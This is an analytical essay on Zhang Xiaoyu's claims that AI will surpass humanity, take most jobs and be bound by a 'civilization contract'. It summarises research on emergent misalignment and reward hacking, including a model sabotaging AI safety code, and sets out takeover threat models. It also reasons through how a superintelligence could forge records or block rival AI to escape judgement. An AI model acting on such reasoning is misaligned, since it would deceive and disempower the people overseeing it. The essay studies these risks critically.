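# Zhang Xiaoyu on superintelligence and whether it will surpass humanity

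## Why Zhang thinks AI will surpass humans

Zhang Xiaoyu (张笑宇) is a Chinese independent scholar who writes on the history of technology and is the author of *AI文明史·前史* ("The Prehistory of AI Civilization", 2025). Zhang gives two arguments that machines will surpass people. The first is based on a general idea about how complex things arise and concerns where AI is heading. The second is a calculation of how much language models already produce and what that output costs. Zhang's forecast about jobs relies mostly on the calculation.

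### Simple rules and large scale

Zhang puts the general idea as a formula: simple rules + large scale = system upgrade. One cell does very little, but enough cells make an animal. An ant follows a handful of rules while the colony finds food and builds a nest. Neurons only fire or stay silent, and a brain thinks. Buyers and sellers haggle over one good at a time, and out of the haggling comes a price system for a whole economy. Zhang calls this jump from a simple system to a complex one emergence (涌现) and puts language models in the same series. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

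1. Large numbers of simple units under simple rules have repeatedly turned into systems of a higher order.
2. A language model is such a system. Its basic training rule is to predict the next token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one), and developers apply that rule at enormous scale.
3. The scale keeps growing.
4. So models will pass into a higher order of intelligence, and nothing marks the human level as the place where upgrades stop.

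For the last step, Zhang relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Zhang admits that the formula is a belief and not proven science. The examples show that upgrades happen, but not how much scale an upgrade needs or which systems get one. A tank of gas, for example, gains no new abilities when its volume doubles.

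The formula also doesn't match its evidence, because a scaling law describes a smooth curve and an upgrade is a jump. Whether anything in a language model really jumps has been in dispute since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In three-digit addition, a standard example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

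Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps may be a mirage produced by the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly. For example, if a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability $p$, it gets an exact match with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from 8% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden gain in ability.

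This doesn't settle every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear once training loss reaches a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains even with continuous metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered a way to reconcile the two camps. They trained models of the same size from different random starting points and found that on some tasks the models split into two distinct groups, one that succeeds and one that fails. The share that succeed changes continuously with scale, but anyone who trains only one model per size sees a sudden breakthrough.

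In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) then looked inside the networks. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. One test asked the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments in training, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The jump in ability coincided with the network learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability.

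So abrupt change is real, at least for narrow skills in small models, but a system upgrade would be a much larger change. A network that learns to copy a sequence has gained one skill, and many such gains may well add up to a smooth rise in general ability. Hanlin Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which relates training compute to the best attainable scores on six benchmarks, across thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of the six, curves fitted to earlier generations held up well for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising over time, which means that something besides the compute spent on initial training was improving. These results support Zhang Xiaoyu's premise that more scale brings more ability fairly well. They give less support to his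 idea of a sudden jump, but his argument may not need one, since ability could also pass the human level through smooth growth.

Another objection concerns the phrase "simple rules". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as those studied in physics and chemistry, complex behaviour arises from simple interactions between simple parts, as fluid flow arises from molecules. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which extract structure from an environment that is already complex. Nearly all of Zhang's examples are knowledge-in systems. An ant's rules are simple to state, but evolution took a very long time to find them, and a language model's training rule is simple only if one ignores the large body of text it is applied to.

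I don't think learning from human text limits AI to human ability. The program AlphaGo started from the best human games of Go, then played against itself and soon became superhuman. To do this, it needed an environment that gave feedback on which moves were good or bad. The formula would be more accurate with a third term for that environment. Whether AI surpasses humans then depends partly on how many human tasks can provide such feedback.

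### The human equivalent

Zhang's second argument starts from present-day AI, which Zhang measures in human equivalents (人类当量), the number of people an AI matches in the amount and cost of its intelligent output, counted in tokens. In Zhang's comparison, a person produces 200 tokens a minute and at most 200,000 a day, for a wage of 100 yuan, while a model produces a million tokens for one yuan.

The arithmetic is correct given its assumptions. A person producing 200,000 tokens a day needs five days to produce a million, at a cost of 500 yuan. The model does it for 1 yuan, or 0.2% of the human cost, which is within Zhang's range of 1% to 0.1%. The daily figure is high for a person, since producing 200,000 tokens at 200 a minute takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. With an eight-hour day at the same daily cost, the ratio would fall just below 0.1%.

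The price is the weak point in the calculation. One yuan resembles a launch offer from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Metronome, its V3 model cost 1 yuan per million input tokens in December 2024, but output cost 2 yuan, and 8 yuan once the promotion ended. The output price matters here because the human equivalent is measured in output. Zhang also concedes that useful output costs a few dollars. The table repeats the calculation using Zhang's figure, read as three dollars per million tokens, and 2026 output prices from The Decoder's *Deepseek makes its 75 percent discount permanent* (2026) and Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). It assumes seven yuan to the dollar.

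| Price used | Dollars per million output tokens | Yuan | Share of the human's 500 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang's figure | 0.14 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Zhang's concession | 3.00 | 21 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, peak hours, August | 1.32 | 9 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak hours, August | 3.96 | 28 | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7, May | 25.00 | 175 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 30.00 | 210 | 42% |
| Fable 5, August | 50.00 | 350 | 70% |

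Of these, only V4-Flash falls within Zhang's range, and only at off-peak rates, which are half the peak price. With a leading American model, the 500-to-1 advantage shrinks to less than 2 to 1. But the last rows are unfair in the other direction, because they compare an expensive model with a person who earns about 14 dollars a day. Fable 5 costs 7% as much as someone who earns 1,000 yuan a day. Machine output is cheaper in every row, but how much cheaper depends on the model and the worker being compared.

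A deeper problem is that people buy tokens to get tasks done. If a model spends $n$ tokens per attempt at price $p$ and succeeds with probability $s$, a finished task costs about $np/s$, plus the cost of checking. A person may need far fewer or far more tokens for the same task. Comparing prices per token works only if a machine's token accomplishes as much as a person's, and we can't tell whether it does by counting tokens.

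Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same conversion in 2024, in the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness*, to estimate how many automated researchers the world's chips could run by 2027. He assumed tens of millions of graphics processors at a dollar an hour each, and 33,000 tokens to the dollar, which was then the price of GPT-4 Turbo. That makes about a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the processors would equal very roughly 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips go to experiments. Using Zhang's figure of 200 tokens a minute would halve both estimates.

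Aschenbrenner, though, counts copies only after assuming systems as good as expert researchers. His essay also treats the exact figures as a plausibility check, and it includes James Bradbury's objection that if sheer research effort mattered so much, tens of thousands of academics would contribute more than they do to progress at the leading labs. Zhang relies more heavily on the count, using it to help show that machines outdo most people in the first place.

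Zhang's separate argument about the quality of intelligence is that models have reached doctoral level and about 1% of people hold doctorates, so models are more intelligent than 99% of humans. This would follow only if everyone with a doctorate were more able than everyone without one. A doctorate reflects several years of training in one subject, and who gets one depends on money, country, age and inclination as well as ability. If the typical holder is at the 90th percentile in some ability, a model that matches that holder outperforms 90% of people at it, however rare the degree is.

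The conclusion may still be true of many tasks, but showing it would take direct comparisons on those tasks rather than the share of people with a degree. Even then, surpassing 99% of people falls short of superintelligence, which means far exceeding the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Zhang's case for superintelligence therefore still depends on the first argument, which Zhang calls a belief.

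### The forecast that AI will take 99% of jobs

Zhang expects AI to take 99% of jobs within a few years. New jobs appeared when earlier machines displaced workers, but Zhang gives two reasons why this time should differ. First, technology now changes faster than one generation replaces another, so a declining trade no longer has time to shrink as its members retire and their children learn something else. Second, AI shortens industrial chains by removing the intermediate steps where new jobs used to appear.

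Others in China share the view that the old pattern no longer holds. *怎样看待AI就业冲击?* ("How should we view AI's impact on employment?"), a Chinese essay translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as a "terminator" able to replace almost all professions. Zhang's two reasons are good grounds for expecting a harder adjustment than in the past, but neither yields the number 99. If the number comes from the doctorate argument, it has the same flaw and also requires assuming that an employer will replace anyone whom a model outperforms on intellectual tasks.

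ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* roughly estimates that about 72% of China's workforce and 47% of America's have jobs that depend on bodily presence and manual skill. If software took every other job in China, that would be 28% of the total. To reach 99%, robots would have to take nearly all the rest within the same few years. Aschenbrenner thinks robotics is mainly a software problem that AI researchers will solve, but he allows that it might cause a delay of a few years. The same essay grants that when machines automate 70% of a job, the remaining 30% becomes the bottleneck, which keeps people employed for longer than a comparison of abilities would suggest.

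The labour market shows strain, though nothing near that scale. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* puts youth unemployment close to 17% in 2026 and describes acute job loss. That figure covers every cause of unemployment, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed. But it is consistent with young people looking for their first office job being affected early.

Zhang's jobs forecast can be checked against employment figures because it has a timeframe, "within a few years". The formula "simple rules + large scale" sets no deadline for superintelligence, so slow progress would not count against it. Aschenbrenner does give dates, predicting AI that matches or surpasses the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both, having argued in 2025 that AI may be a "normal technology", with effects no larger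 than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt. Someone could accept Aschenbrenner's dates for capability and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, since firms take time to reorganize around a machine that can already do the work.

Zhang's remedy is universal basic jobs, which would guarantee people a job rather than an income. The labour economist Cai Fang, a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, sees the problem as less severe. According to Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), he proposes lifelong training, living wages in place of minimum wages, pensions for all older people regardless of contributions, and broader income support that draws on the idea of a basic income. Training and living wages help people who still have work. If Zhang is right about the 99%, few would, and guaranteed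 jobs would mostly consist of tasks that machines could do for less money. The jobs would then exist to give people an income and a place in society, and someone other than a profit-seeking employer would have to pay for them.

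## What a superintelligence would want, and whether it would be humanity's successor

A job guarantee works only while people still control the machines and the money. If a superintelligence took control of both, people's lives would depend on how it chose to treat them. Zhang is fairly hopeful that it would treat them well, mainly because AI learned from what humans wrote.

### The Dark Forest, the dragon and the child

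Zhang argues against the pessimistic Dark Forest theory in Liu Cixin's "The Three-Body Problem" novels. According to this theory, a civilization must destroy any other it discovers. Liu assumes that every civilization puts its own survival first, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays fixed. If Earth discovered an alien civilization, it couldn't tell whether the aliens were friendly. Even friendly aliens might attack out of fear, because they couldn't tell whether Earth was friendly, and Earth would know this. Liu calls this a chain of suspicion, and it makes shooting first the safe move for either side.

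Zhang's reply runs as follows:

1. The Dark Forest needs two parties who cannot read each other's intentions.
2. AI learned from human texts, so it is not alien to people in the way the novels' civilizations are alien to each other.
3. The Dark Forest therefore doesn't describe humans and AI. Nor does the dragon to which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher known for his warnings about AI, compares a superintelligence, since a dragon has no human upbringing.
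4. AI is more like a child who outgrows its parents.
5. If it does harm humanity, the likely cause is a self-destructive tendency in the human wisdom it learned.

Step 2 gives only half of what step 1 requires, because people can't read a model the way it has read a great deal of their writing. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind*. According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"), Pachocki describes an intelligence that arises very differently from a human brain, even though developers feed it human books, papers, conversations and code. Developers can learn something about a model's intentions from the draft reasoning it writes before answering. But models now reason while they use tools, talk to people and coordinate with thousands of other AI agents, which makes it harder to keep that draft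 free of outside interference.

Mutual understanding might not be enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the other side will attack, $L$ the loss if it does, and $c$ the loss from striking first, and assume a first strike always works. Striking first is then the better choice whenever $pL > c$. Better understanding can lower $p$, but if $L$ is a thousand times $c$, a 0.2% chance of attack still justifies a strike. The history of conquest also counts against step 1. 虎嗅网's *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026) ("Welcoming a future of deep disempowerment") compares humanity's prospects with those of Native Americans after the Europeans arrived. Both groups were human and could learn each other's languages, but the Native Americans still lost control of their future.

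Zhang could draw a different argument from the formula. If humans can't seriously hurt a superintelligence, its $L$ is small, and it has little reason to attack out of fear. That would hold whether or not it had ever read a human text. But it wouldn't protect people from a machine that wants what they have, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a Chinese summary of the book, 马四维 explains that a much smarter system with the wrong motives would gather resources and computing power and secure its own survival and freedom of action, pushing humans aside or eliminating them. This argument doesn't depend on a chain of suspicion, so Zhang could refute the Dark Forest completely without answering it.

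### Algorithmic judgement

Step 5 connects to another of Zhang's ideas, algorithmic judgement (算法审判), which holds that algorithms treat people by the standards people's own conduct reveals. Zhang concludes that AI will treat humanity as the top 1% treat the other 99%. The forecast is bleak, but it fits the comparison of AI to humanity's child, since children copy what their parents do as well as what they say.

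Zhang's example is the food-delivery rider, whose work an algorithm schedules. The Chinese magazine Renwu showed how this works in its 2020 report *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*. A former station manager for the delivery company Meituan recalled that the time limit for a three-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. To avoid fines for lateness, riders ran red lights and rode against traffic. Their faster times became part of the data the system used to estimate how long a delivery should take, so the riders' own conduct set the standard they were judged by.

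But Meituan, not the riders, chose the algorithm's purpose, and it could have set the system to ignore any delivery time that a rider could achieve only by breaking traffic law. After the report appeared, Meituan promised riders eight extra minutes of flexibility, and its competitor Ele.me announced a button that would let customers agree to wait longer. The companies changed the standard within days, without any change in human nature. The example shows how an employer can use an algorithm to put pressure on workers, which is a serious problem, but it is weak evidence of what a machine would decide for itself.

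Another difference is that a delivery algorithm learns from records of what riders did, while a language model learns largely from text. That text contains cruelty, but also a huge amount of writing that condemns it, such as Renwu's report. If a model's training data describes the riders, it probably also includes criticism of the system as unfair to them, and the idea of algorithmic judgement doesn't explain why the model would adopt the platform's standard over the journalist's.

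The comparison with the top 1% is also weak because rich people depend on everyone else. They need workers and customers, in many countries they have to worry about voters, and they have to obey laws that the other 99% helped to make. If Zhang is right that AI will take nearly all jobs, a superintelligence would need human labour far less than any elite ever has, so it could treat people much worse than the comparison suggests. It could also treat them better, since it wouldn't have to compete with anyone for a house or a school place.

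### Knowing human values and holding them

Both the child analogy and algorithmic judgement depend on the assumption that a system which learns from human texts adopts the values in them. A model has to represent human values to predict human writing, but those values don't necessarily guide what it does. A successful fraudster, for example, knows what victims care about and uses that knowledge against them.

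In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine could want to cure diseases or to make as many paperclips as possible, and becoming more intelligent wouldn't by itself change its goal. On this view, a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be kind just because it understood kindness.

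Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't refute Zhang's argument, which is about the minds developers are actually building. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect a machine trained on human writing to end up with fairly human goals. Yudkowsky and Soares challenge that expectation more directly. As 马四维 summarizes them, engineers grow an AI by repeatedly adjusting its numbers until its output improves, but they don't know what they have grown. Many different inner motives are compatible with good output during training, so the text's human origin guarantees very little about which ones a model ends up with.

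The disagreement is therefore about how strongly human text shapes a model's behavior compared with everything developers do to it afterwards. Researchers have tested part of this question.

### What happens when the later training changes

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. In an extended version published in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers reported a rate of about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

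All the GPT-4o versions had learned from the same human texts, so those texts can't explain the difference between 0% and 20%. A few thousand examples of bad programming were enough to produce it. This is strong evidence that later training can override whatever a model seemed to have learned from human texts.

One of the control experiments fits Zhang's view better. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer-security class. The broad misalignment nearly vanished. It apparently depended on what the code implied about the person, or character, writing it. A model could hardly react to that difference if it hadn't learned from human writing what deceiving someone means.

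OpenAI researchers found more direct support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They looked inside misaligned models for patterns of activity that had changed during the extra training. The pattern that best controlled the misalignment was also highly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour. So the bad conduct used something the model had already learned from human writing, much as one would expect from step 5.

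Researchers at Anthropic then studied a more realistic case. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In one test, when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. But when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, so that it no longer counted as a betrayal, the cheating stayed similar and the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

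Comparing commercial models can't isolate the effect of later training the way the GPT-4o experiment does, because the models differ in size, age and the mix of text they were trained on. But training on human text, which all the models have in common, can't by itself explain why some behave worse than others.

Zhang's best reply is probably that siblings who grow up in one house also turn out differently. Human text would supply the range of characters a model can play, from the honest colleague to the villain, and later training would select among them. People also do the selecting, since they choose the tasks and rewards and decide whether to release a model that cheats. If a model learns to cheat because its developer rewarded finished work without checking how it was done, it has still learned from human conduct, which is roughly what algorithmic judgement means.

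This reply fits the experiments well, but it makes the child analogy much less reassuring. If human text contains every character, we can't predict which one an AI will have just from knowing that it learned from human text. Step 5 also becomes very hard to test, because almost any harm a machine might do has some precedent in human writing. Useful predictions would have to be based on how a particular company trains a particular model.

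This argument is also in tension with Zhang's case that AI will surpass humans. AlphaGo needed self-play to get beyond the human games it learned from, and AlphaGo Zero became stronger still without using any human games. If AI passes the human level in other fields in a similar way, by trying things and learning from the results, a shrinking share of what it knows will come from human texts, so the training that makes it a superintelligence would also make it less of a child of humanity.

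### "The continuation of our civilization"

Zhang expects AI to become a new intelligent species and describes that species as a continuation of human civilization. This could mean that the machines' culture will come from ours. It could also be meant to console people who are about to be surpassed, or to say that it would be good for machines to replace us. These readings are easy to confuse, but someone can accept the first while finding no comfort in it and opposing replacement.

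The claim that a superintelligence would descend from humanity is the easiest to defend. Language models learned their languages, mathematics and stories from people, so a civilization that grew out of them would have human culture among its origins, even if it later changed beyond recognition. It is less clear whether it would continue human civilization. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, and calls it "a Disneyland without children". Such a society might store every poem ever written, but no one would be there to enjoy them, and most people would want more than that from a successor.

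The child analogy is consoling because parents are often glad when their children surpass them. But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, so leaving something behind is the best they can hope for. Humanity has no such fixed lifespan. If it ended because of its machines, the comparison would be with a child who kills a healthy parent, and few parents would be comforted that the child resembled them. The 虎嗅网 essay is less soothing about losing first place. It quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who distrusts anyone whom AI progress hasn't demoralized, and advises readers to keep asking questions and taking responsibility, which it says AI can't do for them.

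Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, the method by which machines learn from rewards, is a well-known defender of AI as humanity's successor. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for AI to take over humanity's leading role and should not resist it. He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no single authority that could stop the process, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton thinks people can then choose whether to see those beings as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

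Even if all four premises are true, they show only that succession will happen, not whether it would be good. Calling that second question a choice of attitude ignores what the successors would do to people. Sutton's idea of kinship is also quite different from Zhang's. In the same interview, Sutton criticized language models for imitating people instead of learning from their own experience. The successors he describes would be humanity's offspring because humans built them, however little human text they were trained on.

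Zhang's phrase alone could have any of the three meanings. His proposal for a civilization contract, an agreement meant to give a superintelligence a reason to spare humanity, counts against the harshest reading, because someone who welcomed humanity's extinction would have no reason to negotiate its survival. But the proposal is compatible with accepting, or even welcoming, a future in which machines lead and people live on in second place.

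Others reject the idea of a single line of succession. David Daokui Li, an economist at Tsinghua University, and Shuyu Wu also regard AI as a new species, but in *A Grand Global Collaboration* they describe it as an emerging civilization with which humanity must coexist, rather than as humanity's heir. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, treats AI as one small part of human automation technology. The title raises the possibility that humanity could be destroyed without anything taking its place, which can be easy to overlook when AI is described as humanity's child.

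Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, compared AI to a different young creature, a tiger cub, in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He said that people who develop AI are like someone keeping a tiger cub as a pet, which is safe only if they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Unlike Zhang's comparison, Hinton's separates upbringing from the kind of animal, since a tiger cub can grow up in a human home and still become a tiger. Hinton argued that countries won't give up something as useful as AI, so they have to learn how to train it not to want to take over. He suggested that the techniques for this may be largely separate from those that make AI smarter, in which case rival countries could share them without giving up their lead.

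Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closer to Zhang's hopes. In an interview published by Jin (2026), in *Superintelligence development*, Zeng says that an ideal superintelligence would develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism rather than merely follow rules that people impose on it. But while Zhang thinks an AI's upbringing has largely happened already, through the texts it learned from, Zeng thinks the hardest part is still to come and that nobody yet knows how to do it. He warns that a superintelligence would be so powerful that even a small deviation from human values could be catastrophic, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, will probably stop working at that level. He therefore wants developers to put safety first, even if it makes their systems somewhat less capable, and to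 slow down rather than race.

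## The civilization contract and how it could fail

Slowing down would give people more time, but a superintelligence might still arrive, and people could not punish it for breaking its word. With the civilization contract (文明契约), Zhang tries to find another reason for a superintelligence to keep a bargain.

Most bargains hold because breaking them carries a penalty. A tenant who stops paying rent can lose the flat, and a country that breaks a treaty risks sanctions or war. A promise between humans and AI not to destroy each other has no such backing. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that no court could enforce it, because after a breach there might be no courts left and nobody to sue.

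### A bargain that nobody signs

Zhang models the civilization contract on the social contract, the idea that a government's authority comes from an agreement among the people it governs. Zhang treats the agreement as a useful fiction. No population ever signed one, but people who reason as if they had can work out what a government owes them and when it has failed them. Humans and a superintelligence could likewise act as if they had agreed to let each other live.

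The political fiction did have a basis in people's power to harm each other, though. Thomas Hobbes, who gave one of the classic versions in 1651, reasoned that because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, everyone has something to gain from a truce. A century later, David Hume imagined rational creatures too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment. He thought people would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. Humans would be in the same position next to a superintelligence, so Zhang has to find someone else for it to fear.

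Zhang's candidate is its successor. Intelligences arise in a fixed order, which Zhang calls the time sequence: first humans, then Superintelligence 1.0, then a stronger 2.0. The argument goes like this:

1. 1.0 expects a 2.0 that will be strong enough to harm it.
2. If 1.0 destroys humans, or edits the record to hide what it did, 2.0 will find out.
3. 2.0 will conclude that 1.0 can't be trusted and will act against it.
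4. 1.0 would lose more from this than it could gain by destroying humans.
5. So 1.0 leaves humans alone, and 2.0, which expects a 3.0, has the same reason to behave well.

Zhang thinks this binds machines better than it binds people. A human tyrant is usually dead before later generations pass judgement, and those generations are no cleverer than the tyrant's own. A machine doesn't age, so 1.0 could still be running when 2.0 judges it, perhaps only a few years later. 1.0 also couldn't count on fooling 2.0, which would be more intelligent.

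Some invented numbers, which are not Zhang's, show how strong the threat has to be. Say that 1.0 gains 10 by betraying humans and that punishment by 2.0 would cost it 100. A 10% chance of punishment may seem to be the break-even point, but 2.0 might also attack a 1.0 that had behaved perfectly. What counts is the difference that betrayal makes:

$$(p_{\text{betray}} - p_{\text{spare}}) \times 100 > 10$$

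1.0 does better by sparing humans only when betraying them would raise its chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. If 2.0 would attack a predecessor that betrayed humans with 90% probability and one that spared them with 85%, 1.0 does better by betraying them. If the chances are 15% and 2%, it does better by sparing them, even though punishment is much less likely overall.

That difference is roughly the product of three probabilities: that an independent 2.0 ever exists, that it discovers the betrayal, and that the discovery makes it punish a 1.0 it would otherwise have left alone. If each is 50%, the product is 12.5%, which is just enough, but at 45% each it falls to about 9%, which is too low. The argument doesn't need certainty at any step, but doubts about the separate steps multiply. If humans are so little trouble that 1.0 gains only 1 by removing them, about 22% each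 would be enough.

### Whether 2.0 would find out, and whether it would care

2.0 might not discover what 1.0 did if 1.0 controls every copy of the record. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, could help 2.0 detect tampering because it changes if a single character of the file changes. But 2.0 would need the original hash for comparison, and if 1.0 controlled both the files and the hashes, it could alter the files and compute new hashes to match. 1.0 might also choose what 2.0 learns from.

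Physical evidence is harder to erase, because eight billion people leave cities, mines and graves behind. But 1.0 would only need a false story about how humans died, and wouldn't have to hide that they had existed. A pandemic or a nuclear war would be believable, since humans were capable of causing either.

Zhang could answer that 2.0 should treat the absence of humans as proof of 1.0's guilt. Living people would then be the only evidence that 1.0 couldn't easily fake. This seems the best repair to the argument, but the contract would then protect people much less. A few thousand people in a comfortable reserve, brought up on a flattering history of 1.0, might satisfy the rule just as well as eight billion free ones.

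Even if 2.0 knew everything, it might not care how 1.0 had treated humans. That treatment shows how 1.0 behaves towards something weaker, but 2.0 needs to know how 1.0 behaves towards something stronger. Plenty of people bully their subordinates and obey their bosses. 2.0 would learn more from a broken promise than from cruelty alone, because a broken promise shows that 1.0's word is worthless. But the civilization contract is a fiction, so there may be no actual promise for 1.0 to break.

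It's also unclear why 2.0 would need to trust 1.0. Just as 1.0 is too strong to need human cooperation, 2.0 may be too strong to need 1.0's. It could delete a loyal predecessor to free up the computers it ran on, or keep a treacherous one that was useful and too weak to be dangerous. If 1.0's record makes little difference to how 2.0 treats it, the contract gives 1.0 little reason to behave well.

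### A superintelligence without a judge

1.0 would have some influence over whether 2.0 is ever built. If it knows how to make a successor obedient, it can build one that will never punish it. If it doesn't, it has a good reason not to build one, the same reason many people now give for not building a superintelligence. It could also upgrade itself in steps while keeping its memories and aims, in which case 2.0 would just be a more capable 1.0, with no interest in punishing itself for what it did earlier.

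Competition could take these options away. If several companies or countries are building superintelligences, 1.0 can't stop the others from producing something stronger, and it probably doesn't control every copy of the record. So the time sequence works best when there are many competitors. But then a rival that already exists could also punish 1.0, so the order in which the machines appeared matters much less than Zhang supposes.

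Worse, if humans are the ones likely to build 2.0, Zhang's threat would encourage the betrayal it was meant to deter, because 1.0 can get rid of its future judge by stopping humans from building anything. The more 1.0 fears 2.0, the stronger its reason to take away people's laboratories and chips, or to kill them.

The chain could also break down if everyone knows where it ends. Suppose physics limits intelligence and everyone knows 10.0 will reach that limit. 10.0 has no successor to worry about, so it can treat 9.0 however it likes, whatever 9.0 did before. 9.0 therefore gains nothing from a good record and can ignore 8.0's record, and the same reasoning continues down to 1.0. Game theorists call this backward induction. It also applies to Salib and Goldstein's model, in which cooperation between humans and AIs is stable only if the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance.

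Zhang's argument at least partly survives if 1.0 is unsure whether it is the last. With the invented numbers, and assuming that discovery and punishment are certain, 1.0 should hold back if it sees more than a 10% chance of meeting a stronger intelligence. To do otherwise, it would have to be quite confident that it was the last, which may be hard to justify because the stronger intelligence could come from another planet. Even a 1.0 that thinks it is probably the last might decide that sparing people is a worthwhile precaution.

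### Humanity's own record

If each intelligence should judge the previous one by its conduct, 1.0 will begin by judging humans. Salib and Goldstein call humanity's history of granting rights out of kindness, when doing so requires sacrifice, spotty at best. Their example is factory farming, which is legal and common although many of the animals can suffer. They cite research showing that many consumers will pay only a little to prevent that suffering. By the contract's own logic, 1.0 could conclude from this record that humans don't deserve trust. If 1.0 then treated humans as humans had treated pigs, 2.0 might excuse it.

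Zhang could reply that the contract protects an intelligence's makers, and pigs didn't make humans. That would keep the chain intact, but it would base the contract on gratitude instead of trustworthiness, and a selfish 2.0 has no obvious reason to enforce gratitude. The reply is also hard to reconcile with algorithmic judgement, which would make factory farming part of the standard that machines apply to people. People have also banned many forms of cruelty to animals and protected some species at real expense, so the record is mixed, and a machine could find in it either a reason to spare humans or an excuse not to.

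In late 2024 Zhang put the theory to Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, and Claude failed to refute it. This would be strong evidence for the theory only if Claude were much better at refuting false theories than true ones. If Claude failed to refute 95% of true theories of this kind and 80% of false ones, someone who gave the theory a 50% chance of being right should raise that to about 54%. The real increase could be even smaller, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like being agreed with. A fairer test would also give Claude an opposite theory, such as that the time sequence makes 1.0 more dangerous, and see whether it could refute that one.

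Claude also had no successor to fear and nothing to gain from betraying anyone, so it was not in the position of 1.0. Because Claude was not a superintelligence, even a sincere endorsement would have been one more opinion about what a superintelligence would do.

### The technological explosion

Zhang also describes how AI could lead to disaster without attacking anyone. In a "technological explosion", a phrase familiar from Liu Cixin's novels, AI offers people nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and immortality faster than they can learn to manage them.

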